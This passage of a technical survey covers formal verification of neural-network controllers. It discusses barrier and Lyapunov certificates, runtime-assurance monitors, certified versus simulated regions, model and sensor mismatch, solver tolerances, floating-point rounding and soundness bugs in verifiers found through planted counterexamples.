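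| System | States | Proved | Refuted | Fastest | Slowest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arch3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4 seconds | 13 minutes |
| Complex | 3 | 5 | 1 | 5 seconds | 5.5 hours |
| Linear4d | 4 | 5 | 2 | 8 seconds | 6.3 hours |
| Decay | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 minutes | 8.6 hours |

Seven of the 24 candidates were invalid. The 2023 method's program proved five of the seven certificates for Arch3 and none for the larger systems, where it either gave no answer or ran out of memory. However, exact checking takes much longer as the number of states grows. A network of 192 neurons took 13 minutes with two states, while one of 24 neurons took 8.6 hours with six.

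### Training until the loss is a proof

Most methods alternate between training and verification. *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) combines the two. Training passes whole sets of states through the network and bounds its output over each set. The loss is zero only if these bounds guarantee that h has the right sign on all initial states, has the opposite sign on all unsafe states, and moves in the safe direction everywhere on an enclosure of its boundary. Training stops when the loss reaches zero, because a zero loss proves that h is a valid barrier certificate.

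The boundary, where h is zero, moves whenever the weights change, so the program has to find it again in each round. It does this by repeatedly splitting the state space and discarding the pieces in which h cannot be zero. The plant has no free input, as in the method of Ren and colleagues.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues tested 13 benchmarks with two to nine states, ten times each from different random weights. Every run ended with a proof. FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and verification, was faster on four benchmarks and slower on nine. Five of the 13 show the range:

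| Benchmark | States | Set-based training | FOSSIL | FOSSIL's success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | 2 | 19.0 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 100 percent |
| Darboux | 2 | 5.2 seconds | 5.7 seconds | 90 percent |
| Peruffo | 6 | 3.1 seconds | 12.2 seconds | 70 percent |
| Peruffo | 8 | 1.0 second | 47.7 seconds | 80 percent |
| Ratschan | 9 | 1.1 seconds | 1.6 seconds | 100 percent |

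The nine-state system took about a second and the two-state Exponential system took 19 seconds, so the number of states is a poor measure of difficulty in these benchmarks. The eight-state system, for instance, is linear.

The perfect success rate also depends on well-chosen settings. In a separate test, Kranzlmüller and colleagues tried three network architectures with four ways of splitting the state space. On the Exponential benchmark, the best of the twelve combinations succeeded in 90 percent of runs and eight never succeeded. Even on the linear four-state system, the deepest network succeeded in at most half of its runs. A run that never reaches zero loss is inconclusive, because the method does not refute certificates.

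For large groups of vehicles or robots, a single function of all the states is out of reach for any of these methods. Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026), in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, give each agent i its own function hᵢ, which depends only on the agent and a limited number of neighbours. They require

dhᵢ/dt ≥ Σμᵢⱼhⱼ

where the sum runs over agent i and its neighbours, and μᵢⱼ ≥ 0 for every neighbour j. When hᵢ is zero and the other margins are non-negative, the right side is non-negative, so hᵢ cannot fall any further. All the agents then stay safe together.

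### Verification during operation

A machine visits only a tiny part of its state space. With six state variables, a grid with 100 points along each side has 10¹² points to check, while a single trajectory might pass through only about a hundred. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, therefore verify the certificate while the machine is running, and only for states the machine could soon reach.

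At each step, the monitor uses the plant model and the known input limits, but not the policy itself, to compute a set containing every state the machine could reach within a chosen horizon. If this set contains no unsafe state, the monitor does nothing more. Otherwise, it finds the part of the certificate's boundary within reach and checks the polyhedra there. If it finds a violation, it triggers a fail-safe response, such as switching to a backup controller. Aviation engineers call this arrangement runtime assurance.

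The monitor has to look further ahead than the time the backup needs, because the check itself takes time. Suppose the backup needs 5 seconds to bring the machine to a safe state, the control interval is 0.1 seconds, and a check takes less than one interval. The monitor then has to look 5.2 seconds ahead, which allows one interval for the current check and one until the next result.

Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite that approaches another one and must stay within a region around its line of sight. The state consists of three relative positions and three relative velocities. They first ran a conventional verifier on four ReLU certificates and then monitored 323 simulated approaches, looking up to 200 steps, or 20 seconds, ahead:

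| Certificate | Conventional verifier | Approaches with a warning, 40 steps ahead | 200 steps ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | proved in 50 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | proved in 253 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | no answer in 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | refuted in 6 seconds | 5 | 181 |

The third row is the most useful result, because the monitor found violations in a certificate that the conventional verifier could neither prove nor refute. At 200 steps the monitor cleared another 142 approaches, and the published counts do not account for the remaining 17. A warning means that the certificate is wrong somewhere the satellite could reach within the horizon, even if it might never have gone there, so the number of warnings rises with the horizon. The certificate in the last row is invalid, but for 142 approaches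 the monitor found no violation that the satellite could have reached within 20 seconds.

The average check took less than 16 milliseconds, well within the 100-millisecond control interval, but the guarantee requires every check to finish in time. Checks take longest near the edge of the certified set, where many polyhedra lie within reach. Henzinger and colleagues acknowledge that a fail-safe response may come too late there.

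## How much less is certified than works in tests?

A certificate may cover only a small part of what a controller can do. For the one-neuron loop x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) − tanh(x(k)), the certified range matches the true region of attraction, but for most plants nobody knows the true region. Tests help because they overestimate the region, while proofs underestimate it, so the true region lies between the two estimates.

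### Three ways to measure the gap

The region ratio is the volume of the certified region divided by the volume of the starting states that converge in simulation. The gain ratio is the certified bound on a loop's gain divided by the largest gain found in a search for bad inputs. The performance loss is the reward lost by keeping a controller certifiable.

Every state in the certified region converges. Simulation rules out only states from which the loop fails, so the remaining states include the whole region of attraction. The region ratio is therefore a lower bound on the share of the region of attraction that the certificate covers.

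Simulation locates the boundary only approximately, because runs are finite. The true boundary for the one-neuron loop is just under 5. A tester who runs the loop for 20 steps accepts starting states up to 4.84 if a run must end within 0.1 of zero to succeed, but up to 5.01 if a run fails only when it passes 5.5. A certificate can settle some doubtful runs, because the proof covers the rest of a trajectory once it enters the certified region.

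A gain ratio above 1 can come from a loose proof or from a poor search for the worst disturbance. Take the loop x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) − tanh(x(k)) + d(k), where d is the disturbance. Without d, the state at least halves in magnitude at every step, so ‖x‖ ≤ 0.5‖x‖ + ‖d‖ and the gain is at most 2. A constant disturbance of 0.1 moves the state to 0.067, a gain of 0.67, which makes the bound look three times too high. But a disturbance of 0.05 that changes sign at every step makes the state alternate between about 0.1 and −0.1, a gain of 1.99, so the bound is almost exact. Finding out how much of the docking spacecraft's certified gain of 1.15 is slack would require a similar search for its worst disturbance.

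### Published pairs of numbers

Liu, Meng and colleagues (2023) come close to measuring the region ratio in *Physics-Informed Neural Network Lyapunov Functions*, although their plants have no learned controller. One plant is the time-reversed Van der Pol oscillator, whose region of attraction lies inside a closed curve that a simulation can trace. They report certified volumes as percentages, evidently of the true region, since that curve encloses less than two thirds of the box they searched. *Learning Maximal Regions of Attraction on Compact Sets using Taylor Lyapunov Networks* (2024) reports a similar percentage, but checks its Lyapunov function only at sampled points.

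A stronger certificate for the same controller can also serve as the reference. The true region contains both certified regions, so dividing the smaller by the larger gives an upper bound on the share that the weaker certificate covers. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, provide such pairs. They trained each controller and V on a box and certified a region inside it. Without retraining, they then verified the decrease of V on successive rings around the box, until a ring failed or the box reached a preset size. For a pendulum with a strong motor, the average certified area grew from 132 to 821. (The proof leaves out a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium.)

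In the table, two percentages in a row refer to the two certificates in the order listed:

| Plant | States | Certificate | Reference | Certified share | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Van der Pol, mild | 2 | polynomial; neural | true region | 94%; 96% | Liu and colleagues |
| Van der Pol, stiff | 2 | polynomial; neural | true region | 71%; 85% | Liu and colleagues |
| Power system, two machines | 2 | polynomial; neural | true region | 19%; 83% | Liu and colleagues |
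| Globally stable system | 2 | neural, not proved | sampled region | 84% | *Taylor Lyapunov Networks* |
| Linear plant | 1 | one-step LMI; two-step LMI | exact range of discount factors | 29%; 57% | Long and colleagues |
| Pendulum with disturbances | 2 | quadratic, with verifier | largest area without a counterexample | 95% | Junnarkar and colleagues |
| Pendulum with disturbances | 2 | quadratic, with LMI | verifier's region, same V | at most 2% | Junnarkar and colleagues |
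| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | quadratic; neural | same V, larger box | at most 19%; 16% | Ledesma Martin and Pauli |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | quadratic; neural | same V, larger box | at most 22%; 56% | Ledesma Martin and Pauli |

There are no such pairs for the plants with more states. For a magnetic levitation system with three states, *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) shows in a plot that the actual region of attraction is larger than the guaranteed one, but gives no ratio.

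For the planar quadrotor, which has six states, the comparisons do not measure how much smaller the certified region is than the region where the controller works in simulation. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* reports a certified volume of 54.4 for its own method and 3.3 for that of Yang and colleagues. *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021) simulates 10,000 starting states, but only to show that a neural controller stabilises more of them than a linear-quadratic regulator does. The simulations that Yang and colleagues describe start inside the certified region, where the proof already guarantees success.

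Volumes can also mislead. The pendulum's training box runs from −12 to 12 radians, so it includes each physical position of the rod almost four times. In high dimensions, a modest difference in each direction produces a very large volume ratio. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) reports a region for the planar quadrotor about 150,000 times as large as the best earlier method's. With six states, this is a factor of about 7 in each direction. The larger region was also checked only by a search for counterexamples, not by a full proof.

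### Where the loss comes from

Even when V decreases everywhere in the box, its shape affects how much is certified, because the certified region is usually a set V(x) < c that fits inside the box. In the pendulum study of Ledesma Martin and Pauli, the training box has an area of 576. A quadratic V certified an area of 60, and their best neural architecture, PLNet, certified 132 on average. PLNet keeps V between μ²‖x‖²/2 and ν²‖x‖²/2 for chosen numbers μ and ν. The certified set therefore contains a disc whose radius is μ/ν times half the width of the box, and bringing the two bounds closer forces the set to be rounder. With μ = 0.5, lowering ν from 16 to 1 raised the final certified area from 232 to 1,511, based on one training run for each value.

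A more flexible V can certify less. For the vehicle following a path, the quadratic V reached 56 on average after the expansion and PLNet only 24. Liu and colleagues found that a small neural V certified less than a quadratic one for a plant with ten states. *LyZNet* (2024) reports the same result for a competing verification tool, Fossil 2.0, on one example. The opposite happened for the power system, whose equations contain sines that the polynomial method had to approximate. Raising the polynomial's degree did not seem to help.

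Loose bounds on the neurons and other known functions explain the LMI's share of at most 2 percent in the table.

A certificate may also cover combinations of errors that never occur. Suppose the loop is x(k+1) = ax(k) − bc·tanh(x(k)), where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.9 and 1.1. The loop is stable for c below (1 + a)/b. If a and b can vary independently, the worst case is a = 0.4 with b = 1.1, and the limit on c is 1.27. If both depend on the same mass and always rise together, the worst case is a = 0.6 with b = 1.1, and the limit is 1.45. In the second case, an analysis that treats the two ranges as independent cannot certify values of c between 1.27 and 1.45, although the loop is stable for them.

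Sometimes the size of the box limits the certified region. In *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, the certified region fills 88 percent of the pendulum's box, so a better V could add little. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* enlarges the box during training and certifies an area almost six times as large, though for different controllers and a continuous-time model.

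Solver limits can reduce the certified region to nothing. For the quadrotor with a lidar sensor, the verifier had returned no result after 12 hours when it started from the whole box. For the same network and claim, it finished in 0.8 hours when it started from the pieces into which training had already split the box. A study without those pieces would have reported no certified region.

A failed proof can also mean that the Lyapunov function V is wrong, even though the controller works. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* first estimates the region of attraction during training and then removes counterexamples. After the first stage alone, every cart-pole and planar quadrotor controller passed the test with sampled trajectories, but a gradient search found violations of the Lyapunov condition for all of them, so their certificates were false. After both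 stages, the search found no violations for any controller, and the cart-pole controllers also had formal proofs.

### The price in performance

A Lipschitz bound can rule out the best policy, as a small example shows. The plant x(k+1) = 0.8x(k) + u(k) has a gain of 5, so only policies with a Lipschitz constant below 0.2 pass the small-gain test. The best of these come close to u = −0.2x, which leaves 60 percent of the state after each step. Starting from 1, the squared states add up to 1.56. The policy u = −0.8x reaches zero in one step, for a total of 1, so requiring the small-gain certificate raises the total by 56 percent. The policy u = −0.8x does pass a sector test, so requiring that certificate instead does not raise the total.

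The controller with the lower Lipschitz constant is less sensitive to sensor noise, which this cost does not measure. The gain from the noise to the state is 0.5 with u = −0.2x and 0.8 with u = −0.8x.

The published evidence is mixed. For the cart with a flexible rod, guaranteeing a stability margin reduced the reward by about a quarter. In the power grid study of Jin and Lavaei, the policy without a limit was ahead only early in training, so the performance loss depends on when training stops. Both comparisons tested only one limit against no limit. Training the same policy under a series of Lipschitz bounds would show the loss more directly. Barbara and colleagues treat guaranteed stability as a hard requirement and try to keep the loss small by seeking a class of policies that excludes as few good controllers as possible.

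### Better certificates

One response to the gap is to look for a V that follows the true boundary. Zubov's equation, which both Liu and colleagues and the two-stage method use, describes such a function. One form of its solution is

W(x) = tanh(a∫‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt)

where the integral follows the trajectory from x over all future time, and a and p are positive constants. If the trajectory converges fast enough, the integral is finite and W is below 1. If the trajectory stays away from the equilibrium, the integral is infinite and W equals 1. A network that approximates W therefore learns where the region of attraction ends, and a verifier can then prove the decrease of V up to a level just below 1.

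This approach has produced large gains for small systems. For the cart and pole, with four states, the certified volume rose from 0.9 with the best earlier method to 306, but the proof took about 21 hours. For the planar quadrotor, verification took 58 hours and proved only that one set is forward invariant, not that trajectories converge. For a quadrotor in three dimensions, with 12 states, the study has no proof, and the search for violations still found some after long training, although more than a million simulated trajectories from the proposed region all converged.

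### Guarantees from samples

The other response is to accept a probability instead of a proof. By the 3/n rule, a million successful runs show with 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 3 in a million starting states from the sampled distribution fail. The bound is much weaker for any small part of the region. In 12 dimensions, a copy of the region with half the width in every dimension has 1/4,096 of the volume, so only about 240 of a million uniform samples start there. For that inner part, where the quadrotor might spend most of its time, the same rule only bounds the failure rate at about 1.2 percent.

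Conformal prediction uses the scores of past runs to bound the score of the next one. The tester records a score for each of n runs, such as the largest distance from the target, and takes the highest as a threshold. If the next run comes from the same distribution, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1, so it exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most 1/(n + 1), or 1 percent after 99 runs. This probability averages over the test runs as well as the next run, and an unlucky set of tests gives a threshold that is too low. For the threshold from one particular set of 99 runs, the tester can say with 95 percent confidence only that at most about 3 percent of future runs will exceed it.

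The 3/n rule requires the tester to fix the controller and V before drawing the samples. Scenario optimisation allows the samples to choose V, if the problem is convex. Suppose V = xᵀPx must decrease at n random states, and P has m free entries. With confidence 1 − β, the probability that V fails to decrease at a new random state is then at most ε, where

β = Σ C(n, i) εⁱ(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, with i from 0 to m − 1

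and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n samples. For ε = 0.01 and β = 0.05, a fixed V needs about 300 samples. Choosing P for a plant with two states (m = 3) takes about 630, and for one with 12 states (m = 78) about 9,300. The number grows far more slowly than the pieces a verifier may have to examine, but the theorem does not cover the non-convex training of a neural network.

A small share of violating states does not imply a small share of failing trajectories. In a disc of radius 1, the ring between radii 0.1 and 0.1015 covers 0.03 percent of the area, yet every continuous trajectory from outside the ring to the centre must cross it. If V rises in the ring, its decrease elsewhere does not prove convergence. Sampling whole trajectories avoids this problem.

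Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa (2026), in *SCORE*, aim for a claim about every state in a region. They want to show that the largest value of dV/dt is negative, outside a small inner set that they certify separately. Their method has four steps:

1. Start from many random states and climb towards higher values of dV/dt, adding noise at each step.
2. Divide the final values into blocks and keep the largest value of each block.
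3. Fit a distribution with a finite upper end to these maxima.
4. Estimate an upper confidence bound for that end by resampling. Accept the region if the bound is negative and the fit passes a statistical test.

Zanotta and colleagues applied the method to a system with 500 states at a nominal confidence of 99.99 percent. The guarantee holds only if the random walks have reached their long-run distribution, the blocks are large enough and dV/dt has an isolated peak rather than a plateau. They acknowledge that finite runs cannot in general confirm the first condition, and they call the result a conditional statistical certificate.

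High dimensions also make the estimated upper endpoint sensitive to small errors in the fitted shape parameter. For an ordinary quadratic peak with N states, their theory gives a shape parameter of −2/N, which is −0.004 for 500 states. The upper endpoint then lies 250 times the distribution's scale above its location parameter. A fitted value of −0.008 would halve that distance, so an error of only 0.004 can change the conclusion.

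The randomness can also be in the plant instead of the test. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) studies plants with random disturbances. If V is never negative and does not rise on average while it is below c, a trajectory from x reaches the level c with probability at most V(x)/c, since otherwise the average of V would have risen. If V(x) = 0.1c, for example, V stays below c with probability at least 90 percent. The bound holds for each starting state and needs no samples, but a verifier must check the average change in V over the whole region.

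## How can a controller with a proof still fail?

A proof relies on a model of the plant, assumptions about the measurements and a list of forbidden states, and a certified controller can fail if any of these is wrong. The proof can also contain an error, either in its mathematics or in the computation that checked it.

### Plants that differ from their models

Zhang and Xu give several reasons why a plant's coefficients may differ from those in the model: tyres wear, aerodynamic coefficients vary with operating conditions, and engineers know the stiffness and damping of a robot's joints only roughly.

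A delay can do as much damage as a wrong coefficient. The sector test certifies the plant x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + u(k) with the policy −1.4tanh(x). If each measurement reaches the controller one step late, the loop near zero becomes

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) − 1.4x(k−1)

and small deviations grow by about 18 percent per step. For policies of the form −c·tanh(x), the delay lowers the limit on c from 1.5 to 1. If the delay is known and constant, the repair is to add x(k−1) to the plant's state and prove stability again. An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) can cover an uncertain delay.

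A discrete-time proof also covers only the sampling instants. Suppose a vehicle at p = 0.9 metres moves towards a wall at p = 1 at 0.5 metres per second and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. One second later it is back at p = 0.9. If the controller samples once per second, both sampled positions are safe, but halfway between them the vehicle was past the wall, at p = 1.025. If the acceleration is constant between samples taken T seconds apart, and at most 1 metre per second squared in magnitude, the position can exceed the larger of two successive samples by at most T²/8 metres. Moving the wall closer by that amount in the proof fixes the problem. The margin is 0.125 metres for T = 1 but only about a millimetre for T = 0.1.

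When the error is unknown, the usual fix is to prove the claim for a set of models, such as the intervals of Zhang and Xu. A larger set is safer, but fewer controllers can be proved to work for every model in it. In the loop without delay, allowing for an actuator that delivers up to 10 percent too much lowers the limit on c to 1.36, and allowing for up to 20 percent lowers it to 1.25.

Engineers have to estimate the size of the set, usually from data. The largest recorded error may be smaller than the largest possible error, but never larger. If 300 independent measurements all lie within 10 percent, the 3/n rule gives 95 percent confidence that fewer than about 1 percent of measurements under the same conditions lie outside that range. Actuator wear changes the conditions, so the estimate may no longer hold.

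### Staying close to a trusted loop

In *Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Through Keep-Close Approach*, Zenati, Aouf and colleagues (2023) compare the uncertain loop with a reference loop and bound the distance between their outputs, y and ŷ. The reference loop has the same linear plant without the uncertainty, and a controller π* that engineers already trust. The distance is zero at first because both loops start from the same state.

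The difference between the two controllers' outputs has two parts:

π(y) − π*(ŷ) = [π(y) − π(ŷ)] + [π(ŷ) − π*(ŷ)]

The first part depends on the network's slopes and on how far apart the loops already are. The second is the network's error in imitating the trusted controller along the reference trajectory. With an IQC for the plant's uncertainty, a Lyapunov argument then bounds the relative error

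‖y − ŷ‖/√(‖y‖² + ‖ŷ‖²)

over the whole run. This ratio never exceeds √2 for any two signals, so only a bound below √2 carries information. A second bound covers the largest error at any one time. Zenati and colleagues applied the method to a robot arm with one joint and to the guidance of an Apollo lander.

A discrete-time example shows what such a bound depends on. Let the reference loop be x̂(k+1) = 0.5x̂(k) − 0.4x̂(k), and let the network be −0.4tanh(x) on a plant whose coefficient is 0.5 + δ with |δ| ≤ 0.1. Write ζ for the distance between the loops. Since the slope of 0.4tanh(x) lies between 0 and 0.4,

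ζ(k+1) ≤ 0.6ζ(k) + 0.1|x̂(k)| + 0.4|x̂(k) − tanh(x̂(k))|

From a start at 1, this limits ζ to 0.195 after one step, 0.127 after two and less after that. If the reference loop stays at least 0.2 away from every hazard, the uncertain loop is safe too. But if the true coefficient is 0.7, so that δ is 0.2, the loops are 0.295 apart after one step and the guarantee no longer holds.

### Measurements that differ from the state

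Most of the proofs in this field assume that the controller receives the exact state. For example, the safety filter for x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) keeps x at or below 1 by enforcing u ≤ 0.5 − 0.7x. If the sensor reads 0.05 too low and the network always pushes upwards, the filtered loop is x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + 0.535, and x settles at 1.07.

To fix this, the filter can enforce the condition for every state consistent with the reading. If the error is at most 0.05, the filter can use u ≤ 0.465 − 0.7x̂, where x̂ is the reading. The state then stays at or below 1, but with a perfect sensor it settles at 0.93, so the system cannot use all of its safe range.

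For a distance sensor, the manufacturer may be able to supply the 0.05 bound. For a neural network that estimates the state from camera images, the bound has to hold for every image the camera could take, and no equation describes all of those images. Yang, Dai and colleagues avoided this problem in their proofs with partial measurements because their sensors followed known equations.

Current benchmarks for vision networks indicate how much camera movement a proof can cover. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes one called MetaRoom, in which a network must recognise an indoor object while the camera moves by on the order of 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. At that radius, covering one centimetre of movement in a single direction would take 500 separate proofs. Larger radii may be possible, since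 this one was chosen for a benchmark with time limits. Part of the difficulty is that the specification lets each pixel vary independently within its own range, so a proof must also cover images that no camera position could produce.

A generator network can describe the images more closely. Another benchmark in the competition puts a generator before a classifier of handwritten digits. The generator turns an image and a few numbers into a sheared version of the image, and the verifier searches over those numbers instead of over pixels. The proof then assumes that the generator can produce every image that matters. Katz and colleagues applied generative models to image-based controllers in 2021.

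### Hazards missing from the specification

The same filter places no lower limit on x. If the network outputs zero, a state that starts at −1 would hit a wall at −1.5 that is missing from the safety constraints on the third step, even though the barrier condition held throughout. Similarly, the cart-and-pole benchmark of Vertovec and colleagues limits only the cart's position, so the pole can fall without violating the certificate.

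A specification can also cover only the network when the hazard depends on how the network and the system it controls behave together. The ACAS Xu benchmark in the competition contains ten properties of 45 networks that advise aircraft on how to turn to avoid a collision. Three verifiers settled all 186 cases, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples. Each property restricts the advice for some range of aircraft states, but none includes the motion of the aircraft, so a network could satisfy all of them and still fail to prevent a collision.

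Someone can also make a mistake when translating a specification into code. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, such a mistake meant that the mixed-integer method left part of the box unchecked.

No verifier can detect a hazard that nobody has described, so mathematics can't fix this kind of failure. Engineers have to look for missing hazards by analysing the machine's surroundings and testing the machine. Each limit they add also requires a new proof, because two barrier conditions that can each be satisfied alone may be impossible to satisfy together.

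### An error in a theorem

LipSDP, the method of Fazlyab and colleagues for bounding a network's Lipschitz constant, originally had a version that coupled pairs of neurons. For two neurons with slopes between 0 and 1, it relied on the inequality

(Δz₁ − Δz₂)((Δv₁ − Δv₂) − (Δz₁ − Δz₂)) ≥ 0

where Δv and Δz are the changes in a neuron's input and output between two runs. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, showed that this is false. Let the first of two ReLU neurons receive −1.5 in one run and 0 in the other, while the second receives 0 and then 1. The inputs rise by 1.5 and 1, and the outputs by 0 and 1. The left side is (−1)(0.5 + 1) = −1.5. (Their paper works with twice this expression and prints −2 instead of −3, but only the sign matters.)

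The inequality looks plausible because a similar one is true. Within a single run, two neurons with the same activation function are two points on one graph, so the slope restriction applies to the line between them:

(z₁ − z₂)((v₁ − v₂) − (z₁ − z₂)) ≥ 0

*Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) reviews the same pairwise terms in this valid setting. Comparing two neurons across two runs involves four points on the graph, and one neuron may be on a flat part while the other is on a steep part.

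The error can make the bound worthless. Pauli and colleagues give a network with two tanh neurons that computes

f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5

This closely resembles a cosine between −π/2 and π/2, and its steepest slope is about 0.93. Both neurons' inputs change by the same amount, so Δv₁ − Δv₂ is zero and the false inequality becomes −(Δz₁ − Δz₂)² ≥ 0. Δz₁ − Δz₂ equals the change in the output, up to sign, so the inequality implies that the output never changes, and the semidefinite program accepts every positive number as a Lipschitz bound, however small. The same thing happens if we multiply the network's output by ten, and the scaled network would then pass the small-gain test for any stable plant.

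Dropping the pairwise terms and keeping one non-negative weight per neuron repairs the method. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* states it in this form, which gives a bound of exactly 1 for this network.

### Strict inequalities and solver tolerances

A semidefinite solver works with rounded numbers and stops when the inequalities hold to within a tolerance, typically around 10⁻⁸, but stability proofs need strict inequalities. For the unstable loop x(k+1) = 2x(k), the LMI requires a number p with p > 0 and 4p − p < 0, which is impossible. But p = 10⁻⁹ violates the second inequality by only 3 × 10⁻⁹, so a solver with a tolerance of 10⁻⁸ could accept it.

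Requiring p ≥ 1 removes this problem because the violation is then at least 3. Any valid certificate can be scaled to meet this requirement, since any positive multiple of a solution is also a solution. To guard against the same problem, users often require the matrix in the decrease condition to be negative by a margin well above the tolerance.

It is safer still to recheck the solver's answer in exact arithmetic. For the sector proof with c = 1.4, the solver might return a multiplier close to 0.74. We round it to 37/50 and recompute the matrix in fractions. Its diagonal entries are −3/4 and −12/25, its off-diagonal entry is 67/125, and its determinant is

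(3/4)(12/25) − (67/125)² = 1136/15625

This is positive, so the matrix is negative definite and the proof is valid regardless of any solver errors. For larger matrices, one can run Gaussian elimination in fractions and check the signs of the pivots. A network's stored weights are already fractions, but a local sector slope such as tanh(4)/4 is irrational and has to be rounded in the direction that widens the sector.

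### Rounding inside the controller

Proofs usually treat the network as a function of real numbers, but a computer rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the precision and the order of operations. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which equals 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision.

Rounding error can make a controller fail even when its proof is correct. In exact arithmetic, the policy u = 2²⁴ − ReLU(x + 2²⁴) equals −x whenever x ≥ −2²⁴, so the state of the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x(k) + u(k) should shrink to a fifth of its value at each step. In single precision, adding a state of 0.5 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴, so the policy outputs zero. The state grows to 1.04, jumps to −0.76, returns to 0.09 and starts to grow again. The proof that V(x) = x² decreases at each step assumes exact arithmetic, so it doesn't apply to the policy as the computer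 runs it.

Such weights are artificial, but verifiers can give wrong results on ordinary networks too. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) took a pretrained network and searched efficiently for inputs that violated a property a verifier had proved. They also constructed networks that made another type of verifier give false results. They conclude that a verifier must model rounding, exactly or conservatively, in both the network's calculations and its own.

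The conservative way to handle rounding error in a control loop is to treat the total error as a small disturbance. The proof then guarantees convergence only to a region near the equilibrium. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses rounding error for Lipschitz bounds.

Exact verification is still difficult. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), general software verifiers had 15 minutes for each of 912 problems. Most of their results were inconclusive, and 3 percent were wrong. Most of the wrong results were false alarms, but one tool, PeSCo, classified ten unsafe programs as safe.

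Rounding also makes it harder to decide what counts as a counterexample. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted inputs slightly outside the specified range. For example, x ≤ 1 is true for all x between 0 and 1, but with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the input 1.00005 would count as a counterexample. Since 2026, the input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed version of the software. A counterexample whose output misses by up to 10⁻⁴ still earns points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise a tool that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases can still depend on the implementation.

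### Planted counterexamples

A verifier may also have programming errors, which are hard to notice when no other tool can confirm or refute the proof it reports. At VNN-COMP 2023, the verifier Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark, but these later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *SoundnessBench* to test for such errors. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify certain chosen inputs while classifying nearby inputs correctly, then kept only the 206 counterexamples that strong gradient searches could not find. In the two networks where they measured it, the counterexamples lay on average less than 0.001 from an input that the network classifies correctly. A verifier that reports a proof for any of these instances must have a bug, because a counterexample is known to exist.

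The table counts false proofs on the networks where they occurred:

| Verifier | Type of network | False proofs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | average pooling | 10 of 10 |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | average pooling | 7 of 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | average pooling | 10 of 10 |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | average pooling | 4 of 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | tanh; transformer | 29 of 30 |

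PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou produced none, although neither could process the transformers.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both used a library, auto_LiRPA, which assumed that the windows of an average-pooling layer never overlap or leave gaps. Its developers fixed the error, and both verifiers adopted the fix. The fully connected controllers in the earlier sections have no such layers, so the error does not affect their proofs. It does show that agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence if they share code. The cause of Marabou's errors remains unknown. Its developers suspect the connection to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program.

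The benchmark became part of VNN-COMP. Every instance in its 2025 edition had a counterexample, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). The original design mixed in ordinary instances so that developers could not assume a counterexample existed. A second benchmark encodes 100 logical formulas as ReLU networks, half of them satisfiable, so the correct answers are known in advance.

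In 2026, five of the 13 tools had no incorrect results in the main track. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances and had one incorrect result, while NeuralSAT had 94 and nnenum had 58. These counts include missing counterexamples as well as false proofs, so they overstate the number of unsound proofs. On the 12 instances about safety certificates for control tasks with two to six states, three tools proved the same six instances and found counterexamples for the other six.

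The verifier ACT checks its bounds by running the network on sampled inputs and confirming that every intermediate value lies within them. This takes little compute, but samples can miss an error. A stronger check is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. For a proof that splits the box into pieces, the verifier would list the pieces and a linear bound for each. The checker would confirm that the pieces cover the box and that each bound is valid and has the right sign. Such tools exist for some verifiers, and Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition.

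## What has been shown on real machines, and what do regulators accept?

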